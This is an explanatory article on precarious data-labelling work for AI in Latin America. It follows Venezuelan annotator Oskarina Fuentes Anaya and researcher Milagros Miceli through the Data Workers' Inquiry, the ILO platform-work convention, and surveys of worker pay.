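# Oskarina Fuentes Anaya and Milagros Miceli on precarious data work in Latin America

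## Who Fuentes Anaya and Miceli are and what they have produced together

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya is a Venezuelan freelancer living in Colombia who has labelled data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems for more than ten years. Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist who has studied this kind of work since 2018. They have worked together through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project led by Miceli in which data workers investigate their own working conditions and publish their findings. Fuentes Anaya made an animated film for the project in 2024. In the second half of that year, the two also took part in an online panel, a conference keynote and an event at the European Parliament.

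### Data work and the people who order it

Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling, checking or moderating the data on which developers train and test AI models. Much of Fuentes Anaya's work is annotation, which means attaching labels to images, text, sound or a model's outputs so that a model can learn from them. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that data work takes up around 80% of the hours spent on AI development. The estimate dates from 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, so it is a rough guide at best.

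According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), one task Fuentes Anaya knows well is labeling product photos as "jewelry", "clothing" or "bags". Video for self-driving cars takes far more effort, because annotators must mark the vehicles, pedestrians, trees and road markings in every frame. She has also scored Google search results and sorted videos by age bracket, she said in Voxeurop's *Not-so-artificial intelligence* (2025). Content moderation counts as annotation too. In Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology*, the project's organizers point out that when moderators class posts as permissible or not, they also produce material that developers use to train hate-speech detectors.

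Developers then treat the labels as ground-truth data, the correct answers for both training and testing a model. If workers file handbags under jewellery and nobody catches the error, the model learns it and will still score well on a test built from the same labels.

The client who orders the data, called the requester, is usually a technology company or research group, and it writes or approves the instructions. Many requesters use a platform, a website that splits the work into small tasks and pays registered freelancers for each one. Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, was the default choice for over a decade. Appen and Remotasks came to compete with it by managing clients and workers more closely. On some jobs, Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks, first ran the client's data through its own software to produce draft labels, which freelancers corrected. On others, it sent the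 data straight to people. Typically one worker did the task and another reviewed the result.

In 2022, Fuentes Anaya worked from a queue of Appen tasks in her browser. Each entry showed a title, a coded ID in place of the client's name, the number of units in the task and the price per unit, usually a few cents. She clicked on a task to claim it, read any instructions, and watched a tally of her earnings rise in the corner of the screen. Appen chose which tasks to show her based on signals such as her location, speed and proficiency, but the workers MIT Technology Review spoke to did not know exactly how the selection worked.

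People who work for requesters can know just as little. Dylan Baker, an engineer who joined Google in 2017 and fed labelled data into its systems, told Voxeurop that he did not know then that labelling was a job in its own right.

Other requesters buy data work from business process outsourcing (BPO) companies, which employ the workers directly. Telus Digital, a Canadian firm, employs moderators in Germany who review Facebook and Instagram posts for Meta, and Sama, in Nairobi, has done similar work for Meta. These employees have a different legal position from platform freelancers. The Telus moderators who joined the Data Workers' Inquiry had an employer to address and already had a workers' council, while a platform freelancer has an account that the platform can suspend. But employment alone does not make the work secure. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former Sama moderator, used her inquiry to document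 how migrant women there depended on their work visas. The two workforces also overlap. MIT Technology Review interviewed a Kenyan woman who worked for a data-labelling firm by day and logged on to the platform Remotasks at three in the morning. Fuentes Anaya's experience of data work comes from platforms, and her film is about them.

### Why so many of the workers were Venezuelan

Demand for labelled data rose sharply as Venezuela's economy collapsed. Around 2017, carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW, afraid of losing out to Tesla and Uber, were investing billions in self-driving technology and wanted labels that were at least 99% accurate. At the same time, Venezuela was in what MIT Technology Review called the worst peacetime economic catastrophe in any country for nearly 50 years. Florian Alexander Schmidt, a professor in Dresden who studies the labelling industry, described the timing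 to the magazine as "a freak coincidence".

Hyperinflation had made salaries in the local currency nearly worthless, and the platforms paid in US dollars. Fuentes Anaya told Voxeurop that even a few cents a task was better to live on than the Venezuelan minimum wage. The country also had many educated people with an internet connection and no suitable job. Some worked on basic laptops that the government had issued to schoolchildren in better years and that adults had since resold. Rising crime also pushed people toward platform work because it kept them at home.

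By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and they made up 75% of the workforce on each. Registration figures don't show how many people were active, so the number who lived off the work was presumably smaller. Scale AI began recruiting Venezuelans in 2019 through referral codes and a social media campaign, and in early 2020 it built a Remotasks landing page for Venezuela. Two years later the Venezuelan share of Remotasks logins was already falling as the company recruited in Asia, Africa and elsewhere in Latin America.

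Schmidt attributed the Venezuelan boom to a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure, though "good" here seems to mean good compared with other places where people would accept the same pay. Fuentes Anaya remembers power cuts and internet outages by 2019. Getting hold of the money was also difficult, because few places in Venezuela accepted payment from electronic wallets and the black market for changing dollars was full of scams.

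Julián Posada, who teaches at Yale and has written with Miceli, set out during the Covid-19 pandemic to study data work across Latin America. Posada (2026) recalls in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* that his research came to centre on Venezuela because most of the workers he encountered were there. The book draws on interviews with 38 data workers and on analyses of web traffic and annotation instructions. The interviews are few and cannot show how many Venezuelans did this work, but they fit the registration figures. Posada argues in the book that the platforms profit from economic crisis, a harsher conclusion than Schmidt's "coincidence". He discussed the book with Hendrix (2026) in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. The two accounts are compatible, because the crisis may have been luck for the platforms at first, and Scale AI's recruitment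 campaign was a deliberate attempt to make use of it.

### Oskarina Fuentes Anaya

Fuentes Anaya studied oil and gas engineering, did an internship and had a full-time job offer. In the last year of her master's degree, when the economy was already declining, she signed up to Appen because friends told her that "this one actually pays", and she worked on it in breaks from writing her thesis. By the time she graduated, the salary on offer no longer covered basic living costs.

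Fuentes Anaya moved to Colombia, where she also held citizenship, in early 2019. After two short call-centre jobs, she switched to working for Appen full time and bought a more powerful laptop to take better-paid jobs, such as labelling lidar data, the three-dimensional laser scans that self-driving cars use. Tasks then became scarcer, and by November 2024 she was switching between five platforms in a day. Confidentiality agreements prevented her from naming any of them except Appen. A later news report, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, describes her as still working on Appen at 35, choosing film genres, solving maths problems and deciding whether images were AI-generated.

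Her organizing grew out of the same shortage. In 2022 she belonged to Telegram and Discord groups of Venezuelans on Appen. Members of one group had worked out that they each received different tasks, so whoever received a task sent the link to the others, and anyone who clicked in time could do some of the units and get paid. They also kept track of the IDs of clients who graded harshly so they could avoid them. More recently she has relied on a WhatsApp group called "Task Hunters". This network is closer to mutual aid than to a trade union, and she consulted it when she made her film.

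Fuentes Anaya has been unusually willing to use her own name. She went on the record with MIT Technology Review in 2022 despite what the magazine described as threats of retaliation from Appen. Her view of the company was mixed then. She wanted it to become more like a traditional employer, but she also said "I've survived because of this platform". Two years later, in the statement that accompanies her film, *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* (Fuentes, 2024), she described platform workers as "cheap, disposable labor".

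### Milagros Miceli

Miceli came to the subject as an academic. Her early fieldwork took her to the slums of Buenos Aires, where young people labelled data, and to Bulgaria, where she met Syrian refugees labelling satellite images for drones. By 2022 she was a doctoral candidate at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), studying two labelling companies that advertised themselves as ethical alternatives to the platforms. The MIT Technology Review article that profiled Fuentes Anaya, published two years before the film, also quoted Miceli's doubts about such firms.

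Miceli now holds three posts, according to *Milagros Miceli*, her speaker biography for the re:publica conference in Berlin in May 2026. She is research lead at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru founded after Google dismissed her. She also directs the group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, and lectures at TU Berlin. She mainly studies how people produce ground-truth data and who has power over them as they do.

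The Data Workers' Inquiry grew out of Miceli's dissatisfaction with her own career. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she writes that she had published papers and won awards thanks to data workers' stories, while their working conditions had not changed. In mid-2023 she began drafting a different kind of project with Adio Dinika, a political scientist. Camilla Salim Wagner, Laurenz Sachenbacher and Krystal Kauffman, herself a data worker, joined them to form the organizing team, which announced the project on 1 May 2024. The project centers on community researchers, data workers who are each paid to lead an inquiry. From 2023 to 2025 it had 25 community researchers from ten countries, including Fuentes Anaya, and they produced 21 works.

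### The joint record

The public collaboration between the two women falls almost entirely within 2024:

- **By July 2024:** *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*, an animated film about platform work. Fuentes Anaya is its author, and Miceli is one of five editors of the collection it belongs to.
- **26 August 2024:** an online panel, held in Spanish, on the grievances specific to data work in Latin America. Fuentes Anaya spoke and Miceli moderated, according to Data Workers' Inquiry's *Events*.
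- **28–30 October 2024:** a keynote panel at the conference of the International Network on Digital Labor (INDL) in Santiago, Chile. The programme entry, INDL's *The Data Workers’ Inquiry* (2024), has both women among six panelists.
- **21 November 2024:** an event on AI's hidden workers at the European Parliament in Brussels. Fuentes Anaya testified, and Miceli was one of the organizers.

Miceli and colleagues mention Fuentes Anaya's testimony in Brussels without dating it, so the date has to be inferred from other sources. In an advance notice, *AI Workers Go To Brussels*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2024), one of Miceli's fellow organizers, wrote that the delegation would include someone from Colombia but gave no names. He also credited Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Parliament, as a host. Voxeurop reports that Fuentes Anaya spoke there in Spanish, seated next to Baker, who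 had by then left Google for DAIR.

Fuentes Anaya wrote the script for the film *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* with her network of fellow workers and recorded the narration. An artist she already knew did the drawings. Both versions of the film's citation name Fuentes Anaya as the only author. The one recommended in July 2024 listed V. L. Ochoa-Andrade as animator and credited the five-person organizing team, including Miceli, with "coordination"; the later one lists those five as editors of the whole collection. Editors can still influence a work. Miceli has written that she worried almost every day about how far to intervene in the community researchers' drafts, and that each edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal", though she does not mention this film in particular.

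Miceli and six colleagues published the academic methods paper on the project on 15 October 2025. Fuentes Anaya is not a co-author. Her inquiry is one of the paper's three case illustrations, so the account of how she worked is the organizing team's. No article signed by both women has turned up in English or Spanish. In their separate texts, Fuentes Anaya writes about the work as she and her peers live it, while Miceli and her academic co-authors write about how the industry is built and how to study it.

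## How the worker-led inquiry was done and what it reported

### The method and its roots

Miceli and colleagues call their method Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology. It is based on the idea of epistemic authority, which means being treated as someone whose knowledge of a subject counts. The workers choose the question, interview their colleagues and sign the result, whereas in most studies of data work they answer questions and an academic interprets the answers.

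The name goes back to Karl Marx, who in 1880 published a list of 100 questions for French workers about their jobs. He argued that only workers could fully describe the conditions they lived under, and that only they could put them right. He wanted exact information, but he also hoped answering the questions would make people think politically about their work. Trotskyist groups and the Italian movement Operaismo ("workerism") later took up the idea, and the collective Kolinko used it in call centres in 1999. The Telus moderators in Germany stayed closest to the original. They adapted Marx's questionnaire to content moderation, added questions about work-life balance, and used it to interview co-workers for a podcast.

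The inquiry also draws on participatory action research, in which the people who live with a problem help to study it and try to change it. Practitioners of the Latin American version treat learning, political awareness and action as parts of one collective process. Miceli and colleagues take from this version the idea of co-research, a working relationship between academics and workers that continues into activism after the study ends.

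They set out four principles:

- Workers steer the research toward what their own community needs, so that academics do not drop in, collect material and leave.
- Workers count as experts, so they receive pay, use the language they prefer and own what they make.
- Usefulness for organizing comes before academic prestige.
- Each worker decides how much risk to take and whether to appear by name.

Workers take risks when they speak about their jobs. Miceli told Dachwitz, in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, that a Telus moderator in Essen had suffered retaliation in 2023 for testifying at the Bundestag, the German parliament. Migrants who lose their jobs can also lose their visas. In *Data Workers’ Inquiry*, Miceli and Dinika describe a worker whose confidentiality agreement stopped her from telling even her psychotherapist what she did at work. She said she worked in a call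 centre, and the counselling did not help.

### Fuentes Anaya's inquiry, step by step

The group of community researchers seems to have grown from 17 to 25 people, since Miceli and Dinika give the smaller number in an earlier count. Miceli and colleagues divide the process into four steps, though they admit the steps overlapped.

The first step was recruiting and onboarding. The organizing team looked for candidates among workers it already knew and interviewed them. Every candidate had to be a data worker and be involved in organizing at some level. Fuentes Anaya met both requirements because she worked on platforms and belonged to many Facebook and WhatsApp groups for Latin American data workers.

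The team offered each community researcher 50 to 70 hours of work over two or three months at €35 an hour, for a total of €1,750 to €2,450. The rate matched what an entry-level researcher earns at a German academic institution, and it was the most the team could afford. Fuentes Anaya's usual tasks paid one to five US cents each, according to Voxeurop, so she would have had to complete at least 700 of them to earn what an hour of research paid.

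In the second step, the community researchers learn research methods and develop their questions. Each has an adviser from the organizing team and a budget for paying interviewees, illustrators or translators. Fuentes Anaya was the only person from her online groups to join the project formally, but she consulted the others throughout, and together they agreed which problems the film should cover. Neither she nor Miceli and colleagues record how many people took part in those conversations or what they disagreed about.

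The third step is making something out of the material. Fuentes Anaya chose an animated film, and the hard part was fitting complicated working arrangements into a short script without losing the context. The organizing team encouraged people to look for skilled help in their own communities. Fuentes Anaya knew her artist, so she could oversee the drawings directly. This approach did not work for Botlhokwa Ranta, the former Sama moderator, who was unhappy with the first samples for her zine and ended up with a designer in Brazil and an illustrator in Germany.

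Local lawyers check each work before it comes out. Miceli and colleagues write that Fuentes Anaya and her peers thought it best not to name the platforms they work on or the technology companies behind the tasks. Yet in the statement beside the film, Fuentes Anaya writes that she has worked on several platforms, "mainly Appen". Perhaps the group's decision covered only the film itself. Her work for Appen was also already public, because she had spoken about it to MIT Technology Review two years earlier.

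The fourth step is publication and any action that follows. The licence lets anyone reuse the works with credit, partly so that journalists can draw on them without asking the workers for another interview. Fuentes Anaya's inquiry also led to a collective statement and a series of talks.

### What the film reports

The group settled on three grievances: work is scarce, tasks arrive without warning because nobody sets a schedule, and most tasks pay badly. Fuentes Anaya writes that there are others, but these are the main ones.

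The three make each other worse. Earning a few cents for a task is harder to tolerate when another task may not follow. She says tasks come at random intervals, and sometimes not for weeks, so people who depend on the platforms have to stay available all day without pay in case one appears. She told Voxeurop that she sometimes gets up at three in the morning to make a few cents.

Leaving platform work is not easy either. A few months after Fuentes Anaya arrived in Colombia, doctors diagnosed her with type 1 diabetes, and she could no longer manage a normal working day. Krystal Kauffman of the organizing team also turned to platform work because of a chronic illness. Being able to work from home mattered a great deal to both of them. Fuentes Anaya objects to having to be on call all the time for so little money, but she does not ask for the platforms to disappear.

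She also objects to being invisible. She writes that some people assume the work is easy because it happens at home, or that anyone who trains AI for a big technology company must be well paid. Others imagine an office full of advanced equipment. "We are ghosts to society," she writes. She wants companies to recognize that people work day and night to improve their products. She sounds both proud of that work and angry about the terms.

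Miceli and colleagues also stress the importance of online networks among workers, which they see as how people survive where formal labour protection is weak or missing. Fuentes Anaya's experience supports this, since she had been swapping task links with other Venezuelans since at least 2022. But the emphasis comes from the organizing team. In her statement beside the film, she mentions the network mainly to explain who chose the three grievances.

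### The talks and the testimony in Brussels

Fuentes Anaya first discussed these problems publicly with Miceli in the online panel on 26 August 2024. The Data Workers' Inquiry programme lists the other speakers as Alex Chávez, Axel Uriel González Pérez and Camilla Salim Wagner of the organizing team. The organizers provided live English translation, in keeping with the principle that workers should use their own language. The programme does not summarize what the speakers said.

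Two months later, Fuentes Anaya and Chávez were the two community researchers on the keynote panel in Santiago. Miceli and Dinika mention Chávez's inquiry in Venezuela, where a platform paid him in gift cards that he had to trade for usable money. In the abstract on the INDL website, the organizers promised that the two would talk about tasks, working conditions and how workers organize in Latin America. They also promised a discussion of the method's limits.

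The European Parliament event on 21 November 2024 is better documented. The three-hour event was titled "(Un)Artificial Intelligence: Workers Behind the Machine", and Casilli describes it as an outcome of a project that mapped data work in nine European countries. Voxeurop reported Fuentes Anaya saying there that she works without a contract, that platforms pay her by the job, and that she has only ever signed confidentiality agreements with them. Yasser Al Rayes, another community researcher, joined by video from Damascus. He said that workers may not get paid if the power fails during a task, and that a platform can remove people whose connection drops too often.

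Voxeurop's article mixes its account of the session with background and what may be separate interviews, so it is hard to tell which of Fuentes Anaya's remarks the politicians heard. Miceli and colleagues report that she based her testimony on the collective statement, which she and her peers had written to bring together their grievances and demands. She used the same statement in several academic and public presentations. In Brussels she was therefore speaking for a group as well as for herself, but nobody has recorded the group's size.

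The Telus moderators handled publicity differently. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices in the podcast and sent their demands to the European Parliament in a letter, which Miceli read aloud at a hearing. Unlike Fuentes Anaya, they named both their employer and its client, Meta, in their work.

### The demands and the ILO convention

According to Miceli and colleagues, Fuentes Anaya appealed on her community's behalf for better protections and greater visibility for data workers in Latin America. They do not reproduce the collective statement, but her text beside the film gives more detail. In it, she asks the platforms, intermediaries such as Appen, and the technology giants that benefit from the work to acknowledge the workers and pay them enough to cover healthcare, housing, food and the upkeep of a computer. She complains that people have served these companies for years without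 guarantees. She does not name a wage or propose a law.

Miceli told Dachwitz that most of the community researchers want better pay and conditions, more stable contracts and more support, including psychological care for content moderators. She herself thinks people should ask why companies with billions in revenue do not pay more, instead of debating whether two dollars an hour is a lot of money in Kenya or Venezuela.

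About a year and a half after the Brussels event, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* gives the date as 12 June 2026 and lists online data annotation among the kinds of platform work at stake. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work in the platform economy*.

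The convention's terms cover people who work from home for foreign platforms. The ILO explains in its guide, *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work…?*, that the convention covers online work as well as jobs like delivery, and self-employed people as well as employees. A country that ratifies it must apply it to platform workers on its territory, wherever the platform has its headquarters. If Colombia ratified it, the government would have to protect Fuentes Anaya.

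Enforcing that protection against a foreign platform is difficult, as the ILO acknowledges. The convention also requires a country to apply the rules to platforms and intermediaries operating in its territory, but a company with no office in Colombia could presumably dispute that it "operates" there, and a Colombian labour inspector might have nobody to visit. A resolution adopted alongside the convention calls for cooperation between countries but provides no means of enforcement. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

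Some of the convention's provisions fit the Latin American grievances well. It covers payment, social security and the suspension of accounts, and promotes transparency and review when automated systems make decisions about work. That could matter to someone like Fuentes Anaya, whose platform chose which tasks to show her by rules she could not see.

Two of the film's three complaints are that platforms don't guarantee a minimum amount of work or announce tasks in advance, and nothing in the ILO's guide would oblige them to do either. The third is low pay. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that the convention leaves the debates over pay, social protection and employment status unsettled. Employment status could make a practical difference to freelancers because, according to the legal analysis *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy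 Convention, 2026 (193)*, the treaty generally includes the self-employed but lets countries adapt some protections to a worker's status.

The guide also describes duties for platforms and intermediaries without mentioning the requesters who order the data. Fuentes Anaya addressed her message to requesters too.

### How much weight the inquiry can bear

The recruitment rule is the biggest limit on the findings. The organizing team had a good practical reason for it, because people with organizing experience know the risks of speaking out and have contacts who can help. But someone who has joined a group because tasks are scarce is more likely than the average annotator to report that tasks are scarce. The rule excluded people who label images for a bit of extra money and are happy with it. It also excluded people too isolated or exhausted to organize, whose conditions may well be worse. The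 findings could therefore make conditions look worse or better than they are, and there is no way to tell which from the 21 works.

Editing is harder for outsiders to judge. Ranta had gathered an impressive number of interviews but struggled to turn them into a story. The organizing team helped her structure the zine to balance emotion with "critical structural analysis", and hired a copyeditor with her agreement. Because the academics on the team do structural analysis professionally, a reader cannot know how much of it in the finished zine began with Ranta. Miceli and colleagues concede that each intervention risked diluting the worker's voice. They say the method cannot remove this tension and that researchers should face it openly. This admission is honest but general, so readers still don't know what the editors changed in a particular work. A short note on the edits to each piece would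 help.

There is less reason to think the research team influenced Fuentes Anaya's account. Miceli and colleagues credit the script to her and her peers and mention no rewriting by the team. Her central complaint also predates the project, since the shortage of tasks was already shaping her working life when she spoke to MIT Technology Review in 2022.

Miceli and colleagues describe the method as Marxist and committed to fighting exploitation, but one of the community researchers they recruited openly supported neoliberal economic policies and criticized socialism. The team asked whether it had assumed that workers would share its views, and it left the question open. It does not report whether this researcher's opinions appeared in the published work, though that would have helped show how much freedom the community researchers had.

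The workers did not all see themselves as one group. Some moderators in Kenya called themselves tech workers, while a group of platform labellers set themselves apart from moderators, who they thought had better protection. A phrase such as "data workers demand" therefore partly reflects how the organizing team grouped people.

Miceli defends the method by pointing to what insiders can find out. She told Dachwitz that she had interviewed around 100 data workers and would still never know how it feels to depend on the job. Community researchers know what to ask, she said, and their colleagues trust them quickly. Ranta's inquiry is the best evidence for this. She learned through it that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the organizing team set up a fund that paid for new passports and tickets home for 11 women. A researcher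 with a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed these workers.

Miceli and colleagues also make larger claims with less support. They argue that centring workers' experience is the most effective way to understand and address the conditions of AI development, but they do not compare it with other approaches. They also write that the project's findings have directly informed policymakers, citing Miceli's own account of the project.

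Fuentes Anaya's testimony is good evidence of her own experience, including the weeks without tasks, the alarm at three in the morning and the missing contract. It is also good evidence of how the work is organized, because she has done it for a decade on several platforms. She writes that everyone she talks to agrees with her, but these people found one another partly because work was short. She cannot tell from this network how many annotators in Latin America live as she does, what a typical one earns, or whether the platforms keep tasks scarce on purpose. Answering those questions would take broader samples of workers and, for the last one, the platforms' own records.

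## Pay and hours in press reports and surveys

The earnings Fuentes Anaya has reported to several journalists have come close to the Colombian minimum wage in her better months. Surveys in Latin America suggest that many other Venezuelans are as educated and as dependent on platforms as she is, but earn much less on average.

### What Fuentes Anaya earns

MIT Technology Review reported that as a student, Fuentes saved $10 to $15 a week from her work on Appen. Once she was working full time in Colombia with a better laptop, she averaged $70 a week, or roughly $300 a month. Her husband also had a job, and for a while she could stop worrying about money.

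By 2022 Fuentes Anaya's income had become erratic. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. Occasionally a well-paid task brought in $300 within a few hours. She once missed a $100 task because she was out for a walk. After that she walked only at weekends, since clients usually post tasks during their own working hours, and she kept a loud browser alarm on overnight to wake her for new tasks.

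Two articles from 2023 report Fuentes's monthly income. In *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*, published in El País, Medina (2023) put it at $200 to $300. WIRED reported that she earned $280 in a good month, working 18-hour days from her bed, and Futurism's *New Slaves* repeats that figure. El País gives the Colombian minimum wage as $209 and WIRED gives it as $285, perhaps because of exchange rates. Her income in a good month was therefore well above the minimum wage or just below it, depending on which figure is used.

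The press reports also seem to conflict on how many people the money supports. Medina writes in El País that it fed Fuentes Anaya, her husband and their two children, who had no other income. A year earlier, MIT Technology Review had reported that she shared a flat with her husband, mother, aunt, uncle and grandmother. It mentioned no children, but she called her two dogs "my kids", so the children in El País may be the dogs.

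More recent reports give pay per task. AFP (2025) reports 5 to 25 US cents, more than Voxeurop's 1 to 5. Both could be right, since Fuentes uses several platforms, but neither figure gives her hourly pay without the time each task takes. In *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025), a repost of a Rest of World article, she says, "Every year, there have been fewer tasks," so the monthly totals from 2023 may be out of date.

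### Paid time and waiting time

If Fuentes Anaya worked 18 hours a day for 30 days, she worked 540 hours, and $280 comes to 52 cents an hour. If she took weekends off, it comes to about 71 cents. But the 18 hours presumably include a lot of waiting, so her rate while doing tasks must have been higher.

A 48-hour week is about 208 hours a month, so the monthly minimum wage of $285 that WIRED reports works out at $1.37 an hour. If tasks paid at that rate, Fuentes Anaya would have needed about 204 hours of them to earn $280, and would have spent the other 336 hours waiting. That is just under seven hours of tasks and more than eleven hours of waiting a day. The split is hypothetical, but it shows how a platform could truthfully claim to pay the minimum wage to someone who earns far less than that for each hour she keeps free for work.

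Other hourly figures depend just as much on which hours people count. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale AI, told MIT Technology Review that workers in Venezuela averaged a little over 90 cents an hour on Remotasks. Andrea Paola Hernández, a Venezuela-based reporter on the same article, opened an account to check and earned 11 cents in two hours, which included a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at a penny each. A newcomer's first two hours are a poor guide to what an experienced worker earns. Park's average is also hard to interpret, because he did not say whether it covered training, waiting or rejected work. Posada's research points to pay as low as 50 cents an hour in Venezuela during the pandemic, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

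Some finished work also goes unpaid. Torres (2024) writes in *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* that platforms' terms of use let clients refuse a task unilaterally and give the worker no way to respond. A refusal can also lower the worker's score or cost them the account. Fuentes Anaya told MIT Technology Review that nearly everyone in her task-sharing group had been suspended at least once. Suspended workers lose any money they have not yet withdrawn. Appen once suspended her for "dishonest answers". Customer service agreed that this was an administrative error, but she pleaded for months in machine-translated English before she got her account back.

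### Gift cards and legal liability

Even when workers are paid on time, the money can be hard to use. Alexis Chávez, who joined Fuentes Anaya on the panel in Santiago, has worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk from Venezuela for nearly ten years, and Amazon has always paid him in credit for its own shop. For *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, Chávez (2024) interviewed seven workers from Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya. The interviews took place online in April and May 2024 and lasted about forty minutes each.

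Gift-card credit does not cover basic needs, so the workers look for ways to convert it into money and lose a significant percentage when they do. Chávez calls this "almost" a second job. His interviewees want to choose between gift cards and bank deposits. The seven interviews establish that the problem exists well beyond Venezuela, but not how many workers have it or how much a typical worker loses.

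*Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes Venezuelan workers on other platforms passing their earnings through several layers of companies, individual brokers and black-market dealers. Earnings quoted in dollars may therefore overstate what workers can spend.

Ruba, another community researcher, looked at the contracts workers sign. He joined a platform after losing his job in the pandemic, attracted by the idea of setting his own hours. In the statement for his video, *Artificial AI*, Ruba (2024) says that others dictated his pace and that clients often rejected his assignments, with no way for him to contact them. He was finally put off when he read his contracts and realized that he was taking legal responsibility for the data. He does not quote the clause, so it is hard to say how a court would treat it, but it would leave a freelancer carrying a risk that a company would normally bear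 for its employees. An Intercept Brasil investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *How the artificial intelligence industry profits from an unprotected digital working class*, found that Brazilians working for Appen, Telus and OneForma had fragile contracts and little chance of claiming labour rights.

### How typical she is

The best comparison comes from Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*. They ran a questionnaire of more than 100 questions as a paid task on Microworkers, a US-based platform popular in the region. They posted the Spanish version in December 2020 and the Portuguese one in January 2023. In 2022 they also used the Spanish version on a second platform, Clickworker. They interviewed 22 workers in Venezuela, 15 in Argentina and 15 in Brazil.

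| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Have a university degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Use the earnings for necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Do more than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |

Fuentes Anaya resembles the Venezuelan group in most respects. Nearly two thirds of its members had a degree, often in a technical subject such as engineering, and three quarters lived mainly on data work. Her gender is less typical, since only 36% were women.

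The big difference is income, since the Venezuelans averaged $70 a month and Fuentes once averaged that in a week. Part of the gap probably comes from where she lives. Appen's chief technology officer, Wilson Pang, told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusts its pay per task to the local minimum wage. She also had years of experience, a better computer and friends who passed her tasks. If anything, her earnings make the work look better paid than it was for most Venezuelans.

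In Argentina, data work is usually a sideline. More than half of the survey respondents saved the money, often to get dollars while inflation eroded their wages, and about a third earned almost nothing. One reason they don't do more data work is that they might not find enough tasks. This supports Fuentes Anaya's complaint that tasks are scarce, and the respondents depend on the work much less than she does.

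The Brazilian sample was nearly two thirds women, many of them mothers without a well-paid main job. Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2024) report in *Microwork in Brazil* that workers averaged 15.5 hours of paid platform activity a week. At $112 a month, that is about $1.67 an hour, before counting time spent waiting. Since a few high earners pull up the average, many people probably make less. The report's headline figure, that these workers earn 31.5% less than the general population, covers their income from all sources and doesn't measure pay per task.

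More than a quarter of the Brazilians and many Venezuelans started work in the early morning because clients post new tasks on their own schedule. Fuentes Anaya's alarm at three in the morning is an extreme example of this common routine.

Tubaro and colleagues warn that statistical representativeness "hardly" applies, because nobody knows how many platform workers there are or who they are. Their respondents used Microworkers or Clickworker and had time for a long questionnaire, so the survey excluded people who had given up on platforms and people who worked only on Appen. The top bracket for activity starts at just over 20 tasks a month, which groups casual users with people who do hundreds. But recruitment did not depend on activism, as it did in the Data Workers' Inquiry, and respondents still reported low pay.

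The International Labour Organization has since surveyed more than a thousand people in 21 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025). That is an average of about 50 people per country. The survey also covers web-based platform work in general, which can include programming and design as well as annotation, so it is better evidence on online work across the region than on what a Venezuelan annotator earns.

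Like Fuentes Anaya, many Venezuelan data workers rely on other workers. In Tubaro and colleagues' sample, Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality to join online groups of data workers, whereas only 22% of Brazilians took part in such groups, mostly as readers. Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025) combined survey data with interviews in *Uninvited Protagonists* and found that workers use these contacts mostly to cope with bad conditions or bend the rules in their favour, and less often to resist openly. Sharing links to Appen tasks, which raised Fuentes Anaya's income without changing Appen's pay rates, seems to be an example of bending the rules.

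### Why people can be proud of badly paid work

Chávez and Ruba both sound much like Fuentes Anaya. Chávez writes that he is grateful for Mechanical Turk, which helped him through Venezuela's financial turmoil, but in the same statement he objects to how it pays him. Ruba found it exciting to work with data for AI.

This makes sense if people compare the job with their alternatives. According to Tubaro and colleagues, the average Venezuelan wage was $138 a month, which was too little to buy a household's basic food and kept losing value to inflation. But the respondents' average of $70, though paid in dollars, was about half that wage. The platforms were a better deal for people who could find plenty of tasks, or whose local pay was very low, than for the average respondent.

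Workers can also take pride in skills that the platforms don't pay for. Many of the tasks are dull and repetitive, but doing them on an old laptop, in a second language and between power cuts takes ingenuity. Venezuelans told Tubaro and colleagues that they researched clients to work out what they wanted, programmed keyboard shortcuts and wrote bits of code to beat the competition. Workers can be proud of these skills and still be underpaid, so pride or gratitude in survey answers does not show that the pay is fair.

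### What the companies say

Appen's spokesperson Christina Golden told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that the company prided itself on paying above the minimum wage. She said it closed accounts because of fraud, such as workers using software to appear to be in a richer country. Tubaro and colleagues confirm that some workers do this, but fraud does not explain the months Fuentes Anaya lost to an error that Appen admitted. A year later, El País asked Appen about its Venezuelan freelancers. The company replied that it deeply valued its workers but did not answer specific questions about their conditions.

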